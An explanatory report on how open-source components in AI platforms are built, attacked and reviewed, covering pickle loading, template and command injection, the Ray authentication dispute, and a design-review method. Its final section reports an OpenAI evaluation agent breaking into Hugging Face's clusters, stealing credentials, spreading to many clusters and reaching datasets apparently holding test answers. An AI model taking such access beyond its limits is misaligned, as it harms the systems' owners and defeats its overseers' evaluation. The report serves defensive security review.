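# Security design and review of open-source components in AI platforms, and the risk from small maintainer teams

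## What AI platforms take from open source, and who checks it

An AI platform is the set of programs that an organisation runs to offer a service that relies on a language model, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent. Much of that software is usually open source, meaning that its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Each third-party library, server or tool in the platform is a component. Organisations use open source mostly to save money and time. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software without it.

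Much of the software around a language model is also young, quick to change and used outside hardened production environments, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which proposes a way of testing agent systems by attacking them. The risks the paper lists are ordinary, such as a server without a password or a configuration file that exposes access keys.

### One request through the platform

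Suppose a university employee uploads a supplier's contract to the university's chat assistant and asks whether it conflicts with the purchasing policy.

The employee does this in a web front end, the program that serves the chat page, signs people in and stores their conversations. One example is LibreChat, which is released under the permissive MIT licence. Brown University's *LibreChat* describes an installation on the university's own infrastructure. Another front end, Open WebUI, has a licence that requires users to keep its branding, and it is debatable whether that still counts as open source. The sign-in page is the platform's first trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of the system.

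LibreChat then needs a model to send the question to. An administrator can point it at a model gateway, a server that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to whichever model the organisation has chosen. LiteLLM's *Getting Started* lists typical gateway features: one interface to more than 100 models, budgets per user or team, logging and automatic retries. LibreChat's *LiteLLM* describes a setup in which the front end holds only a key to the gateway, and the keys to the model providers stay in the gateway's own configuration. This is convenient, but it gives one component access to every prompt and every provider key. Harmful code in a gateway library could therefore affect every request, and LiteLLM's published package has already been compromised.

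Comparing a contract with a policy takes several steps, and an agent framework organises them. In LangChain's LangGraph, the developer lays the work out as a graph of steps that share state. Some steps are fixed code, and others leave the decision to the model. One step might extract the contract's text, another might search the policy documents, and another might ask the model to compare the two. LangGraph saves the state as it goes, so a run can resume after a failure, and it can pause while a person inspects or edits that state. LiteLLM's gateway can route requests to agents as well as to models, so a platform may have the gateway in front of the agent, behind it, or both.

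When the agent needs text from the model, it calls an inference server, which keeps the model in the memory of graphics processors and computes the answers. vLLM is one such server and accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's interface. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists it in a survey of projects beside a rival, SGLang, both under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes the agent's logic as running mainly on ordinary processors, with a router assigning each model call to one of several engines based on how busy each engine is and what it has cached. The agent application builds the prompts and interprets the output, so the serving system receives only standard model calls. This suggests that the inference server has little basis for deciding whether this employee may read that contract,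 and that the front end, the gateway or the agent has to enforce the rule. An organisation that rents its models does not run its own inference server; the gateway sends the call to the provider.

Loaders bring in everything else. A data loader turns the uploaded contract into plain text, and Open WebUI, for example, works with the extraction engines Tika and Docling. The contract came from a supplier, so the loader is also a trust boundary, though it rarely looks like one. A model loader reads the model's weights, usually at start-up, before any employee has typed anything. The PyTorch framework saves weights by default in pickle, a Python format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can run code, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. Hugging Face, which runs a large public hub for models, developed a simpler format, safetensors, in response. But *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle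 file scanner* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, still describes the use of pickle as pervasive.

### How a component reaches the platform

Each of these components needs components of its own. A project's direct dependencies are the packages named in its configuration, and its transitive dependencies are the packages that its other dependencies need. Installing LiteLLM takes one command, which downloads the packages LiteLLM needs, the packages those need, and so on. They come from a package registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.

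*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced these chains for 3,859 applications uploaded to Hugging Face. The applications named 6,089 libraries, counting each version separately, and those libraries brought in another 2,773. No developer in the sample had named these additional libraries, which made up about 31% of the total. The share may well be higher for a single application, because the 2,773 appear to exclude any library named by another application in the sample. Applications on a public hub may also differ from a company's production platform.

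*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the repositories of 52 open-source language models and counted 482 Python packages, 388 of them from outside Python's standard library. Only 11% appeared more than ten times, and 60.1% appeared just once.

A dependency can also change how exposed a component is. vLLM's *Security* warns operators that PyTorch, which the vLLM server uses to coordinate its processes, can open a network service that listens on every network interface by default. PyTorch's developers intend that behaviour, and vLLM's developers do not fully control it. A review of only vLLM's own code could miss it.

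Each package has at least one maintainer, a person who can accept changes into the project or publish its releases. Maintainers are a much smaller group than contributors, who only propose changes. LibreChat, which began as one developer's project, now has 366 contributors, but that figure does not show how many of them can accept changes. After a maintainer accepts a change, an automated build pipeline, often called CI/CD, tests, builds and publishes the software. Anyone who installs the package relies on the source code, the pipeline and the security of the account that uploads to the registry. Reading the source on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, does not check the pipeline or the account.

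Liu and colleagues divide the life of a vulnerability into its introduction in the first affected release, its discovery, its fix and its disclosure, which can come before or after the fix. Disclosure is normally through a security advisory, a public notice that names the affected and fixed versions. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number gives everyone the same identifier for the flaw, and databases add a severity score. Scanning tools check the component versions in a platform against those databases.

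A clean scan is limited evidence of security because scanners cannot report vulnerabilities that have not been disclosed. In Liu and colleagues' data, the median vulnerability went undisclosed for 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in Python packages generally. Many projects also do not act on disclosed vulnerabilities. Among the repositories that list their dependencies, 75.8% included at least one version with a known vulnerability, although this figure somewhat overstates the danger because a project can list a vulnerable version without ever running the faulty code.

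### Vulnerabilities and malicious releases

A vulnerability is an accidental flaw in a component that an attacker can use. It does no harm until an attacker finds it and can reach it. Liu and colleagues found that, in packages with reported vulnerabilities, a median of 87.5% of versions were affected, so going back to an older version seldom helps.

A malicious release is a published version of a component to which someone has deliberately added harmful code. The attacker does not need to reach the platform, because the organisation installs the code itself, and the code runs with whatever access the component has. The harmful version is normally a new one, and earlier versions are usually clean.

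*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how attackers exploited a vulnerability to publish versions of Ultralytics' popular package of computer-vision models that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Developers noticed a discrepancy in the package on PyPI and raised it on GitHub, while users of other projects that depended on Ultralytics separately reported the mining. The main discussion gathered more than 150 interactions as people worked out what had happened. Vulnerability databases can be far slower to list an issue, with Nguyen and colleagues citing delays of up to 392 days.

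The remedies for vulnerabilities and malicious releases conflict. When a vulnerability is disclosed, it helps to install the fixed version quickly, because the advisory informs attackers as well as defenders. With a malicious release, it helps to wait. Many organisations use a cooldown, a rule that nobody installs a new release until it has been public for a set number of days, in the hope that someone else notices the problem first. A company that installs every release within hours gets fixes the same day, but it gets malicious versions just as quickly. A company that waits two weeks would probably escape a malicious version, but during those two weeks it also runs software with publicly described flaws. Pinning a dependency to one exact version involves the same tradeoff, because it blocks fixes along with unexpected changes.

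Zorz reports that AI tools now find flaws fast enough to push organisations to patch sooner, and that more attackers are planting malicious packages. Each component in an application needs its own patch and release, in sequence, so a fix deep in the dependency chain may require several new versions before it takes effect, and somebody has to trust each one.

### Who could check the code

Four parties are in a position to look, and each normally looks at something different.

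- Maintainers look at the changes that people propose to their own project. Zorz describes the usual arrangement as a vetted group of trusted contributors who decide what enters the official code. They have less reason to read the packages that their project depends on. They do know what the software is for, and Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, urge them to write that down as a threat model: what they are building, how someone could break it, what they will do about it, and how well they did.
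- The registry controls who may publish under a package's name. Some hosts also examine content. Hugging Face's hub, which does for models roughly what PyPI does for packages, displays the Python modules that a pickle file imports. The visitor still has to judge whether those imports are harmless.
- Security researchers choose their own targets and look for flaws that an attacker could exploit. By custom they report privately, so that maintainers can prepare a fix before the public hears of it. Some also build tools: Fickling, from Trail of Bits, can restrict a pickle file to an approved list of imports as it loads. More researchers need not mean more coverage. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people reporting the same flaw at about the same time, after running the same AI tools on the same code.
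- The company that deploys a component tends to test whether it does the job and to scan it for published vulnerabilities. It alone knows how it has configured the component and what data sits nearby, which is why Aniszczyk and colleagues tell companies to distrust severity ratings from outsiders. vLLM's developers leave operators a good deal to do, including a firewall that admits traffic only to the main port and a reverse proxy, an intermediary server that passes on approved requests and blocks the rest. Many companies lack even a list to start from. According to Zorz, the vast majority of open-source applications come without an SBOM (software bill of materials), a machine-readable list of the components inside a product.

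None of the four parties on this list is routinely responsible for reading a component and all its dependencies in full before each update, and the law requires only some of them to check anything.

An organisation that chooses and looks after open-source components can start with each component's design, because what a component can reach is hard to change once a platform relies on it. The next step is to check whether the project has enough maintainers and whether anyone besides the author reviews a change. Even a good project will receive vulnerability reports, and its capacity to handle them determines how soon fixes arrive. The organisation can then remove dependencies it does not need, decide when to update and when to wait, and protect the path from source code to published release. Containment comes last because it is for cases where all these measures have failed, but its limits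 have to be in place before the component goes live.

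## Which design flaws recur in AI components, and why

Most published flaws in AI components are familiar programming mistakes. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's database for security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. They kept the 295 advisories, covering 133 packages, that contained a keyword such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" or "vllm".

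Filtering by keyword is imprecise, so they also checked each package by hand. They judged that 84 packages exist to run or organise language models, and these accounted for 226 of the advisories. Another 16, such as the database Milvus, often appear in AI systems but work without a language model (34 advisories). The other 33 had little to do with language models (35 advisories).

Advisories label flaws with entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software mistakes. These were the ten most frequent labels across all 295 advisories, including the 35 on unrelated packages:

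| Weakness | Count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 | The program runs an outsider's text as code |
| Unsafe deserialization | 22 | Rebuilding a saved object from an outsider's data runs code |
| Command injection | 22 | An outsider's text changes a command that the program builds |
| Operating-system command injection | 19 | The same mistake, in a command to the operating system |
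| Cross-site scripting | 19 | A visitor's browser runs an outsider's text as part of a web page |
| Path traversal | 18 | A crafted file name leads outside the permitted folder |
| Inefficient regular expressions | 14 | A crafted text keeps a pattern search busy for a very long time |
| Resource allocation without limits | 12 | One user can claim as much memory or computing time as they like |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | 11 | Requests can exhaust the server |
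| SQL injection | 11 | An outsider's text changes a database query |

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of code weakness specific to language models, so reviewers can still use the tools and checklists they already have.

The catalogue describes the mistake in the code but includes little about how an attacker reaches it. Shifat and colleagues therefore took a random sample of 100 from the 260 advisories on packages with a definite or possible link to language models. Two of the researchers independently labelled each advisory using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some advisories (37) received more than one label. Supply chain was the most common label, with 44 advisories. Excessive agency, where a model has more permissions or autonomy than it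 should, had 20, and prompt injection, where someone's input steers the model against its developer's intentions, had 18.

The supply-chain label behind the 44% seems mostly to mean an accidental flaw in a library that other software relies on, rather than a malicious release. OWASP's definition of supply-chain risk mentions compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, but the weaknesses that most often accompanied the label were operating-system command injection (nine advisories) and missing authentication (six).

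Advisories also cover only the flaws that somebody found and published. An advisory requires someone to accept that the behaviour is a flaw, and developers sometimes don't. Researchers probably favour popular projects, so a package may have no advisories because nobody looked for flaws in it, and the difference between 24 and 22 in the table means very little. The study includes no packages outside AI, so it cannot show whether AI components have more flaws than other software.

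Developers' discussions fill part of this gap. Nguyen and colleagues, who described the Ultralytics attack, collected about 2.2 million posts on Hugging Face models and the GitHub projects linked to them. They used keywords and a trained classifier to identify 312,868 security-related posts. Only 320 of these were linked to a CVE number, so nearly all the security issues developers raise in these discussions stay outside the formal record.

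Much of it would not qualify for an advisory, though. Nguyen and colleagues read a sample of 753 posts and gave them 1,525 labels. The largest group, with 325 labels, covers crashes and incompatible software, which count because their definition of a security issue includes accidents that make a system unavailable. Code execution had 229 labels, of which 85 were for unsafe loading of files. Deployment had 182, most commonly for insecure default settings and users' misconfigurations. Problems with a model's inputs and outputs had 164, and problems with data had 77.

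The figure of 85 probably overstates how much developers talk about unsafe files. About half of the sample came from Hugging Face, although it supplied less than 3% of the security posts, and people go there mainly for model files. Still, the posts and the advisories point to the same ordinary problems.

### Saved data that can run code

A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding a saved Python object. Some create plain values such as numbers and text. Others name a function and call it with arguments, because pickle cannot rebuild many objects any other way.

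Python carries out these instructions as it loads the file. If an attacker wrote the file, one instruction can call a function that starts another program. This happens before the loader returns anything, so the application cannot inspect the object first. The attacker's program then has the same access as the process that loaded the file. On an inference server, that access usually includes the model and the users' prompts.

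Safetensors, Hugging Face's alternative for model weights, has no such instructions. A file consists of a short header, which gives the name, number type and shape of each array of weights, followed by the numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to request a function call, but an attacker could still supply weights that make the model behave badly, or look for a bug in the loader. Safetensors is also less flexible, since it cannot store arbitrary Python objects.

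Using safetensors protects a platform only if the loader refuses pickle files. If the loader accepts both formats, whoever supplies the model can choose pickle. Some model repositories also include Python code that runs with the model, and safetensors does not protect against that code.

Many developers know about the problem. In the posts that Nguyen and colleagues read, some called pickle "inherently insecure" and recommended safetensors. Someone proposed that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, should refuse pickle unless the user explicitly allowed it. Others suggested loading or running untrusted material in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, but few projects adopted sandboxing because it was complicated to build.

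This flaw appears in network messages as well as model files. Programs that run on several machines have to exchange objects, and some inference servers used pickle to do so. An attacker who can connect to the port where such a server listens for these messages can exploit the flaw without a malicious model.

### Outside text that becomes a template or a command

Software for language models often assembles text from templates. A prompt template might contain fixed instructions and a gap for the user's question. Template engines such as Jinja, which is common in Python, can also evaluate expressions inside the template, for example to loop over a list of documents.

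Using a template engine is safe when the developer writes the template and the user's text only fills gaps in it, because the engine does not evaluate that text. It becomes unsafe when a program accepts a whole template from a user, or pastes the user's text into the template before the engine runs. The engine then evaluates any expressions the user wrote, and unless the developer has restricted the engine, those expressions may reach Python functions that run commands.

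Shifat and colleagues give the example of spacy-llm, a package that adds language models to the spaCy text-processing library. A template injection flaw in it let an attacker run arbitrary code. The attack on Ultralytics also began with a template injection, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

Command injection works the same way. Suppose a document loader converts files by building a command from the converter's name and the uploaded file's name. If the loader passes that command to the operating system's shell as one string, the shell may run part of a crafted file name as a second command. The developer can avoid this by running the converter directly, without the shell, and passing the file name as a separate argument.

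In an agent, the model may write the text that reaches a command. Shifat and colleagues describe an advisory in which an attacker's prompt influenced the arguments a model gave to a tool. The system forwarded those arguments unchecked to an interface that executes commands. They also found this path from prompt to tool to command in a separate product built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

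Ten of the 100 advisories combined prompt injection with excessive agency, and seven of those ten also involved improper output handling, which means using the model's output without checking it. As with any other command injection, the developer has to validate the arguments. But in an agent, it is easier to miss that the arguments are untrusted. In the earlier example of the university assistant, the supplier who wrote the contract could influence the arguments without logging in.

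These counts may be too low. GitHub's advisory format has no field for whether a language model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to infer this from each description. They could miss the model's role if an advisory described only the faulty function.

### Interfaces without authentication

A server program that listens for connections only at its machine's internal address cannot be reached from other machines. Developers have good reasons to make it listen on every network interface instead, for example to use a laptop to reach a graphics server in another room, but then anyone who can reach the machine can try to connect. If the program has no login, the internal address was its only protection, and changing that one setting removes it.

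A user of ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows, warned in a post that people were copying the option for listening on every network interface without understanding it. The user said this had left more than 1,000 instances on the public internet, open to complete takeover. Nguyen and colleagues cite the post but did not check that number.

Missing authentication also makes other flaws far worse. A server that uses pickle for messages between two machines is hard to attack on a locked-down network, but if its port is open, anyone who can connect can attack it. The severity of such a flaw therefore depends on how the operator has set up the network, and developers and security researchers can disagree about whose responsibility that is.

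### The Ray dispute

Anyscale develops Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python and AI work across a cluster of machines. In August 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox (2023) told Anyscale that Ray's dashboard and client interface accepted jobs from anyone who could connect. A job is code that Ray runs on the cluster, so anyone with a connection could run any program there.

Bishop Fox rated the flaw, CVE-2023-48022, critical and classed it as missing authentication for a critical function. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Bishop Fox also showed how an attacker could use Ray to reach the cloud account it runs in. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, Ray's machines had full permissions over the account's virtual machines and storage by default.

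Anyscale did not accept that the missing authentication was a vulnerability, or even a bug. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that Ray exists to run arbitrary code on request, and that its security boundary lies outside the cluster. By this reasoning, anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside the boundary and may run any code they like, so a bug that lets them run code gives them nothing new. Anyscale fixed the four other flaws that researchers had reported, but on this view they were ordinary bugs.

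The argument works for the four bugs, because a user who can already run any program on the cluster gains little from a clumsier way to do it. It is weaker for the missing authentication, because it depends on everyone who can reach the port being entitled to run code. Authentication checks whether they are, and Ray left that check entirely to the operator's network.

Anyscale also said it left out authentication because it feared that users would trust a login too much and neglect to isolate their clusters, so that authentication would provide only "the facade of security". This is a real concern, since a password on a public server is a poor substitute for a firewall. But Anyscale acknowledged in the same post that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer.

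Attackers were using the open interface before the CVE record appeared in November 2023. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, dates the first known campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The targets included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals.

The dispute made the flaw harder to find. Oligo Security, which investigated the campaign, reported in *ShadowRay* that many development teams and most static scanning tools did not treat the disputed flaw as a concern, so an operator could get a clean scan result and still be running an open cluster. Anyscale responded in March 2024 with a tool that lets operators test whether their ports are reachable from outside, according to Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024).

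NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, still marks it as disputed and wrongly classifies it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. Bishop Fox did find a flaw of that kind in Ray, but it has a different CVE number. The firm's original post swapped the two numbers, which may explain the error. Errors like this one carry over into counts of flaws by category, such as the one by Shifat and colleagues.

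Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign, in which attackers in November 2025 were using the same open interface to take over clusters and spread to others. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes Oligo's estimate that more than 230,000 Ray servers were by then exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, and an exposed server has not necessarily been attacked. Even so, many operators had evidently not kept their clusters on the isolated networks that Ray's developers assumed.

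Anyscale added authentication the same month, almost two years after promising it. Saglam (2025) called it a missing layer in Ray's security in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. With authentication on, every request must include a token, a secret string that all machines and users of the cluster share. Saglam wrote that authentication would initially be opt-out, but operators of the first version had to switch it on. VulnCheck's advisory *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* classifies that default as a separate vulnerability with a severity of 9.3.

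What an operator gets today depends on the version. Ray's documentation and its later edition describe these stages:

- From version 2.52, tokens are available, but the operator has to enable them.
- From 2.59, Ray enables tokens by default for local clusters. An operator who starts a cluster's main machine by hand without having created a token still gets an open cluster and a warning.
- From 2.61, every cluster requires a token unless the operator explicitly disables authentication. The main machine refuses to start without one.

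Ray's token does not expire, Ray stores it as plain text, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Everybody uses the same token, so operators cannot use it to give one person fewer rights than another. Operators who run Ray on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, can instead grant access to individual users through Kubernetes' own permissions.

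Ray's security documentation still tells operators to enforce isolation outside the cluster and to use tokens in addition to that isolation. Ray does not isolate jobs from each other, so operators who need to keep two workloads apart should run them on separate clusters. Anyscale has therefore kept most of its original position while conceding that the cluster should authenticate requests.

A later flaw shows why network isolation alone was a weak defence. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU119863 Improper authentication in Ray* (2025) describes how a malicious website could use a visitor's browser to send requests to Ray's job interface. If the visitor is a developer with access to the cluster, the requests come from inside the trusted network, so a firewall that blocks outside traffic does not stop them.

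The Ray case partly supports two common explanations for thin security design. The first is that developers wrote these tools for research on trusted networks and operators later exposed them. In its own statements, Anyscale describes Ray as designed for a trusted network, but not as only for research. The research part is therefore an inference, and Anyscale was already running a commercial service on Ray in 2023.

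The other explanation, also well documented for Ray, is that some components are meant to run code. Ray exists to run its users' code, but that doesn't explain why it accepted code from unauthenticated users. Anyscale later added token authentication without changing Ray's purpose, and Saglam notes that the company's hosted service already had similar authentication. The omission looks more like a choice about who should secure a cluster than a product requirement.

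### Copied code in inference servers

By contrast, the inference servers that used pickle for messages did not need to run code from those messages. In 2024 Oligo's researchers found that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models, received messages over the network through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Llama Stack used a convenience function that receives a message and immediately loads it with pickle. The connection had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the server.

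Oligo then looked at other inference software and found nearly the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes the findings, which The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) covered in November 2025. The developers responded in quite different ways:

| Project | Response by November 2025 | What it means for an operator |
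|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format | A message can no longer request a function call |
| Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | As for Llama Stack |
| TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key | The key now needs protection |
| vLLM | Left the old engine unfixed; the newer default engine is unaffected | Anyone who switches the old engine on is still vulnerable |
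| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Network isolation is still necessary |
| Sarathi-Serve | No fix | Unsuitable for an untrusted network |

Replacing the format is the strongest of these repairs because it removes an ability the server never needed. A key only limits who can use that ability. It is a reasonable fallback where changing the format would break too much, but a compromised machine that holds the key can still attack the others.

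Accounts differ on whether vLLM fixed the flaw. Oligo lists it as fixed because vLLM replaced the vulnerable engine with a safe default. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), states that the maintainers decided not to fix the old engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They explained that a fix would have been invasive and that the flaw affects only installations that split a model across several machines, which they did not expect to be common. They advised anyone with such an installation to use a secure network. Both accounts are accurate, but an operator who reads only "fixed" might not check which engine is running.

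The maintainers may well have been right about their priorities. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) explains that the flaw is in the secondary machines, which load whatever arrives on their connection to the primary one. OSV rates it 8.0, which is high but below critical, and the rating assumes an attacker on a neighbouring network who already has some access. Oligo calls the same flaw critical. The Hacker News gives two scores for Llama Stack, 6.3 and 9.3. These disagreements, like the Ray dispute, are probably about how far to trust the network.

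Oligo also reports thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of them clearly on production inference servers. The total doesn't show how many were vulnerable, because ZeroMQ is also used by plenty of software unrelated to AI.

Oligo says six projects ended up with the same mistake because developers copied code from one project to another. The evidence is strong for SGLang, where the vulnerable file opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also says that Max Server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang, though it does not quote the code. For the other projects, copying is an inference from the similarity. Teams could have made the same choice independently, because the ZeroMQ library for Python included the unsafe function and, according to Oligo, the documentation for such functions rarely warns of the danger.

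A flaw in copied code can go unnoticed even when everybody behaves responsibly. An advisory from vLLM's maintainers lists only vLLM, so a scanner won't flag SGLang's copy of the file until somebody publishes a separate advisory. SGLang's maintainers may not hear of the flaw either, unless they follow vLLM. A reviewer can find such copies by searching a component's source code for the unsafe function.

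Oligo's researchers suggest a broader cause. They write that the open-source AI community values performance above everything, that projects move very fast, and that developers routinely borrow parts from each other. They add that code-generation tools repeat common examples, whether or not they are safe. These explanations are plausible, but they are the opinion of a security vendor. Neither Oligo nor Shifat and colleagues measured how quickly developers wrote the affected code or how carefully anyone reviewed it.

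Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation either, since Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft all had the flaw in their own projects. A large company may still assign only a few people to a project, and its name on the repository does not show how many people review each change.

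## Reviewing a component's design and limiting what it can reach

Before a platform relies on a component, the organisation deploying the component can review its design, which takes far less time than reading all the code. The reviewer works out who can send data to the component, what the component does with that data, and what an attacker could reach after taking it over. The last question matters even for a well-written component, because it may have undiscovered vulnerabilities.

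### Five steps of a design review

The reviewer first draws a data flow diagram showing the component, everything that exchanges data with it, and an arrow for each exchange. For the document loader in the university's chat assistant, one arrow shows the supplier's contract arriving from the web front end, and another shows the extracted text going to the agent. There are probably other arrows to a disk for temporary files and to a service that collects logs. The diagram should also show every password and key that the loader holds. Many programs receive these as environment variables, which are settings that a program gets when it starts.

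One box per running program is usually about the right level of detail for the drawing, because an operator can give each program its own account and network rules. A single box for the whole platform hides the loader, while a box for every function makes the drawing unreadable. If the drawing looks just like the diagram in the project's documentation, the reviewer has probably copied that diagram, which shows the installation the developers had in mind. The reviewer should compare the drawing with the running system, including its open ports, outgoing connections and environment variables.

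The second step is to mark each trust boundary. For every arrow, the reviewer asks who could have written the data. The supplier still wrote the contract, even if an employee signed in and uploaded it. A reviewer can mark only the platform's outer edge and trust everything inside, much as Anyscale did with Ray, and this can be reasonable for a cluster that a single team uses. Marking the boundaries between components takes longer, but it shows how far an outsider's file travels. It is a bad sign if the sign-in page is the only boundary on the drawing, or if the reviewer trusts an arrow just because it is internal.

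Next, the reviewer lists every input that can lead to code running. Saved objects, templates, file names that end up in a command, a model's arguments to a tool, and configuration files that name a function for the program to load are easier to miss than scripts and plug-ins. One way to find them is to search the source code for functions that load objects, evaluate templates or start other programs, and trace each one back to the input that reaches it. For each input, the organisation can switch off the feature that uses it, accept only a safe format, or keep the feature and isolate it.

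The list should also include inputs that let the sender choose which file the component opens or which address it fetches. No outside code runs in these cases, but the component may expose a file that contains its passwords. If the finished list has no data or configuration files, the reviewer probably looked only for what developers call code.

The fourth step is to read the project's security policy, if it has one, for attacks that the developers do not defend against. The policy is often in a file called SECURITY.md. For example, vLLM's developers leave the firewall to the operator, and Ray's developers tell operators to isolate the cluster themselves. The most useful documentation is specific enough about what could go wrong for a reviewer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Apollo, which makes API software, documents a diagnostic job that sends its access token to other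 machines without checking their certificates. Apollo warns that someone who intercepts the traffic could capture the token, but adds that the token expires after ten minutes and, with the standard account, gives no access to stored secrets.

Other security policies contain little more than an e-mail address for reports, so recording that a policy exists is not enough. The reviewer can ask the maintainers what they assume about the network and the users, test the component, or assume that it has no protection. The last option is the safest, but the organisation may build protections the component already has.

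Finally, the reviewer writes down which protection the platform must add for each gap. The organisation may instead drop the feature, choose another component or accept the risk, in which case the record should name the person who decided. Part of the record for the university's loader might look like this, where a "worker" is a program that handles jobs in the background.

| Gap | Protection the platform adds | Check |
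|---|---|---|
| The loader opens files from outsiders | A separate worker that does nothing else | From inside the worker, try to read the agent's files |
| The loader has no login | Only the front end can connect to it | Try to connect from another machine |
| A file can make the loader fetch a web address | The network blocks the worker's outbound connections | From the worker, request an outside address |
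| The loader receives all of the platform's environment variables | The worker gets one key, which can only store its results | List the worker's environment variables |

An entry such as "deploy on a secure network" is too vague to test. Someone should run each check before the component goes live and again whenever the component or the network around it changes.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

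In July 2026 an AI agent system from an evaluation at OpenAI got into Hugging Face's production systems through an uploaded dataset. Hugging Face described the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and gave a much more detailed account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the second account's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

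Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) points out that the intruder began with no credentials and no network route to Hugging Face's cluster. But the intruder could upload a dataset, which comes with a configuration file that a worker on the cluster reads. It first filled this file with remote addresses, including one for the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine information about itself and temporary credentials. Hugging Face's dataset library rejected all the addresses because none were on its list of permitted ones.

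The intruder then read local files through HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers that lets a file keep its raw data in a second file. The uploaded dataset listed the worker's environment variables and source code as the second file, and the worker returned their contents, including keys to Amazon's cloud and a database password. Later the intruder put a Jinja template in a field meant for a number. The loader evaluated the template, which let the intruder run any Python code in the worker.

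The two accounts describe the first path differently. On 16 July Hugging Face counted both paths as code execution and called the first a "remote-code dataset loader". According to the later account, which is more detailed and presumably more accurate, the first path only read files and ran no code. A review therefore has to look for inputs that can open a file, because a reviewer who checked only for code execution could have found the template and still missed the password leak.

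Hugging Face's cluster runs on Kubernetes, which runs programs in units called pods, spread across machines called nodes. From inside the worker's pod, the intruder obtained the node's credentials from the metadata service. The list of permitted addresses no longer helped, because the intruder was running its own code and could bypass the dataset library. It then used the node's credentials to ask the cluster for tokens belonging to a storage driver, a system program that attaches disks to pods.

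trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains why those tokens were so useful. The storage driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and Hugging Face had no admission policy (a rule that the cluster applies before it accepts a new pod) to refuse dangerous ones. The intruder started a pod with access to the node's entire file system, took full control of the node, and spread to eleven nodes.

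Six minutes after taking the first node, the intruder logged in to an internal database with a password found in the worker's environment variables. It then read the cluster's stored secrets, including a single object that held 136 keys, according to Delinea. One key let the intruder enrol its own devices in the company's private network. Another was the credential for a connector, an internal service that links to several clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential on all of them and given it full administrator rights, so the intruder became administrator of two clusters within one second and then reached most of the others that accepted the credential.

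The only customer content the intruder reached was five datasets, which seem to have contained solutions to the tests in OpenAI's evaluation. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or packages. These are the victim's own findings, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that no independent forensic report has confirmed them.

The table lists, for each stage, a question from the design review and the repair Hugging Face announced. The company announced most of the repairs on 16 July. Delinea and noze report the change to the metadata service, based on the later account.

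| Stage | Question that would have raised it | Announced repair |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset's configuration exposes the worker's files | Which inputs can make the loader open a local file? | Hugging Face closed the path |
| A template in the configuration runs code | Which inputs can lead to code running? | Hugging Face closed the path |
| The worker obtains the node's credentials | What can the worker connect to that it does not need? | Pods can no longer reach the metadata service |
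| The storage driver's rights lead to control of nodes | What can each account create, and would anything refuse a dangerous pod? | Stricter admission controls; rebuilt nodes |
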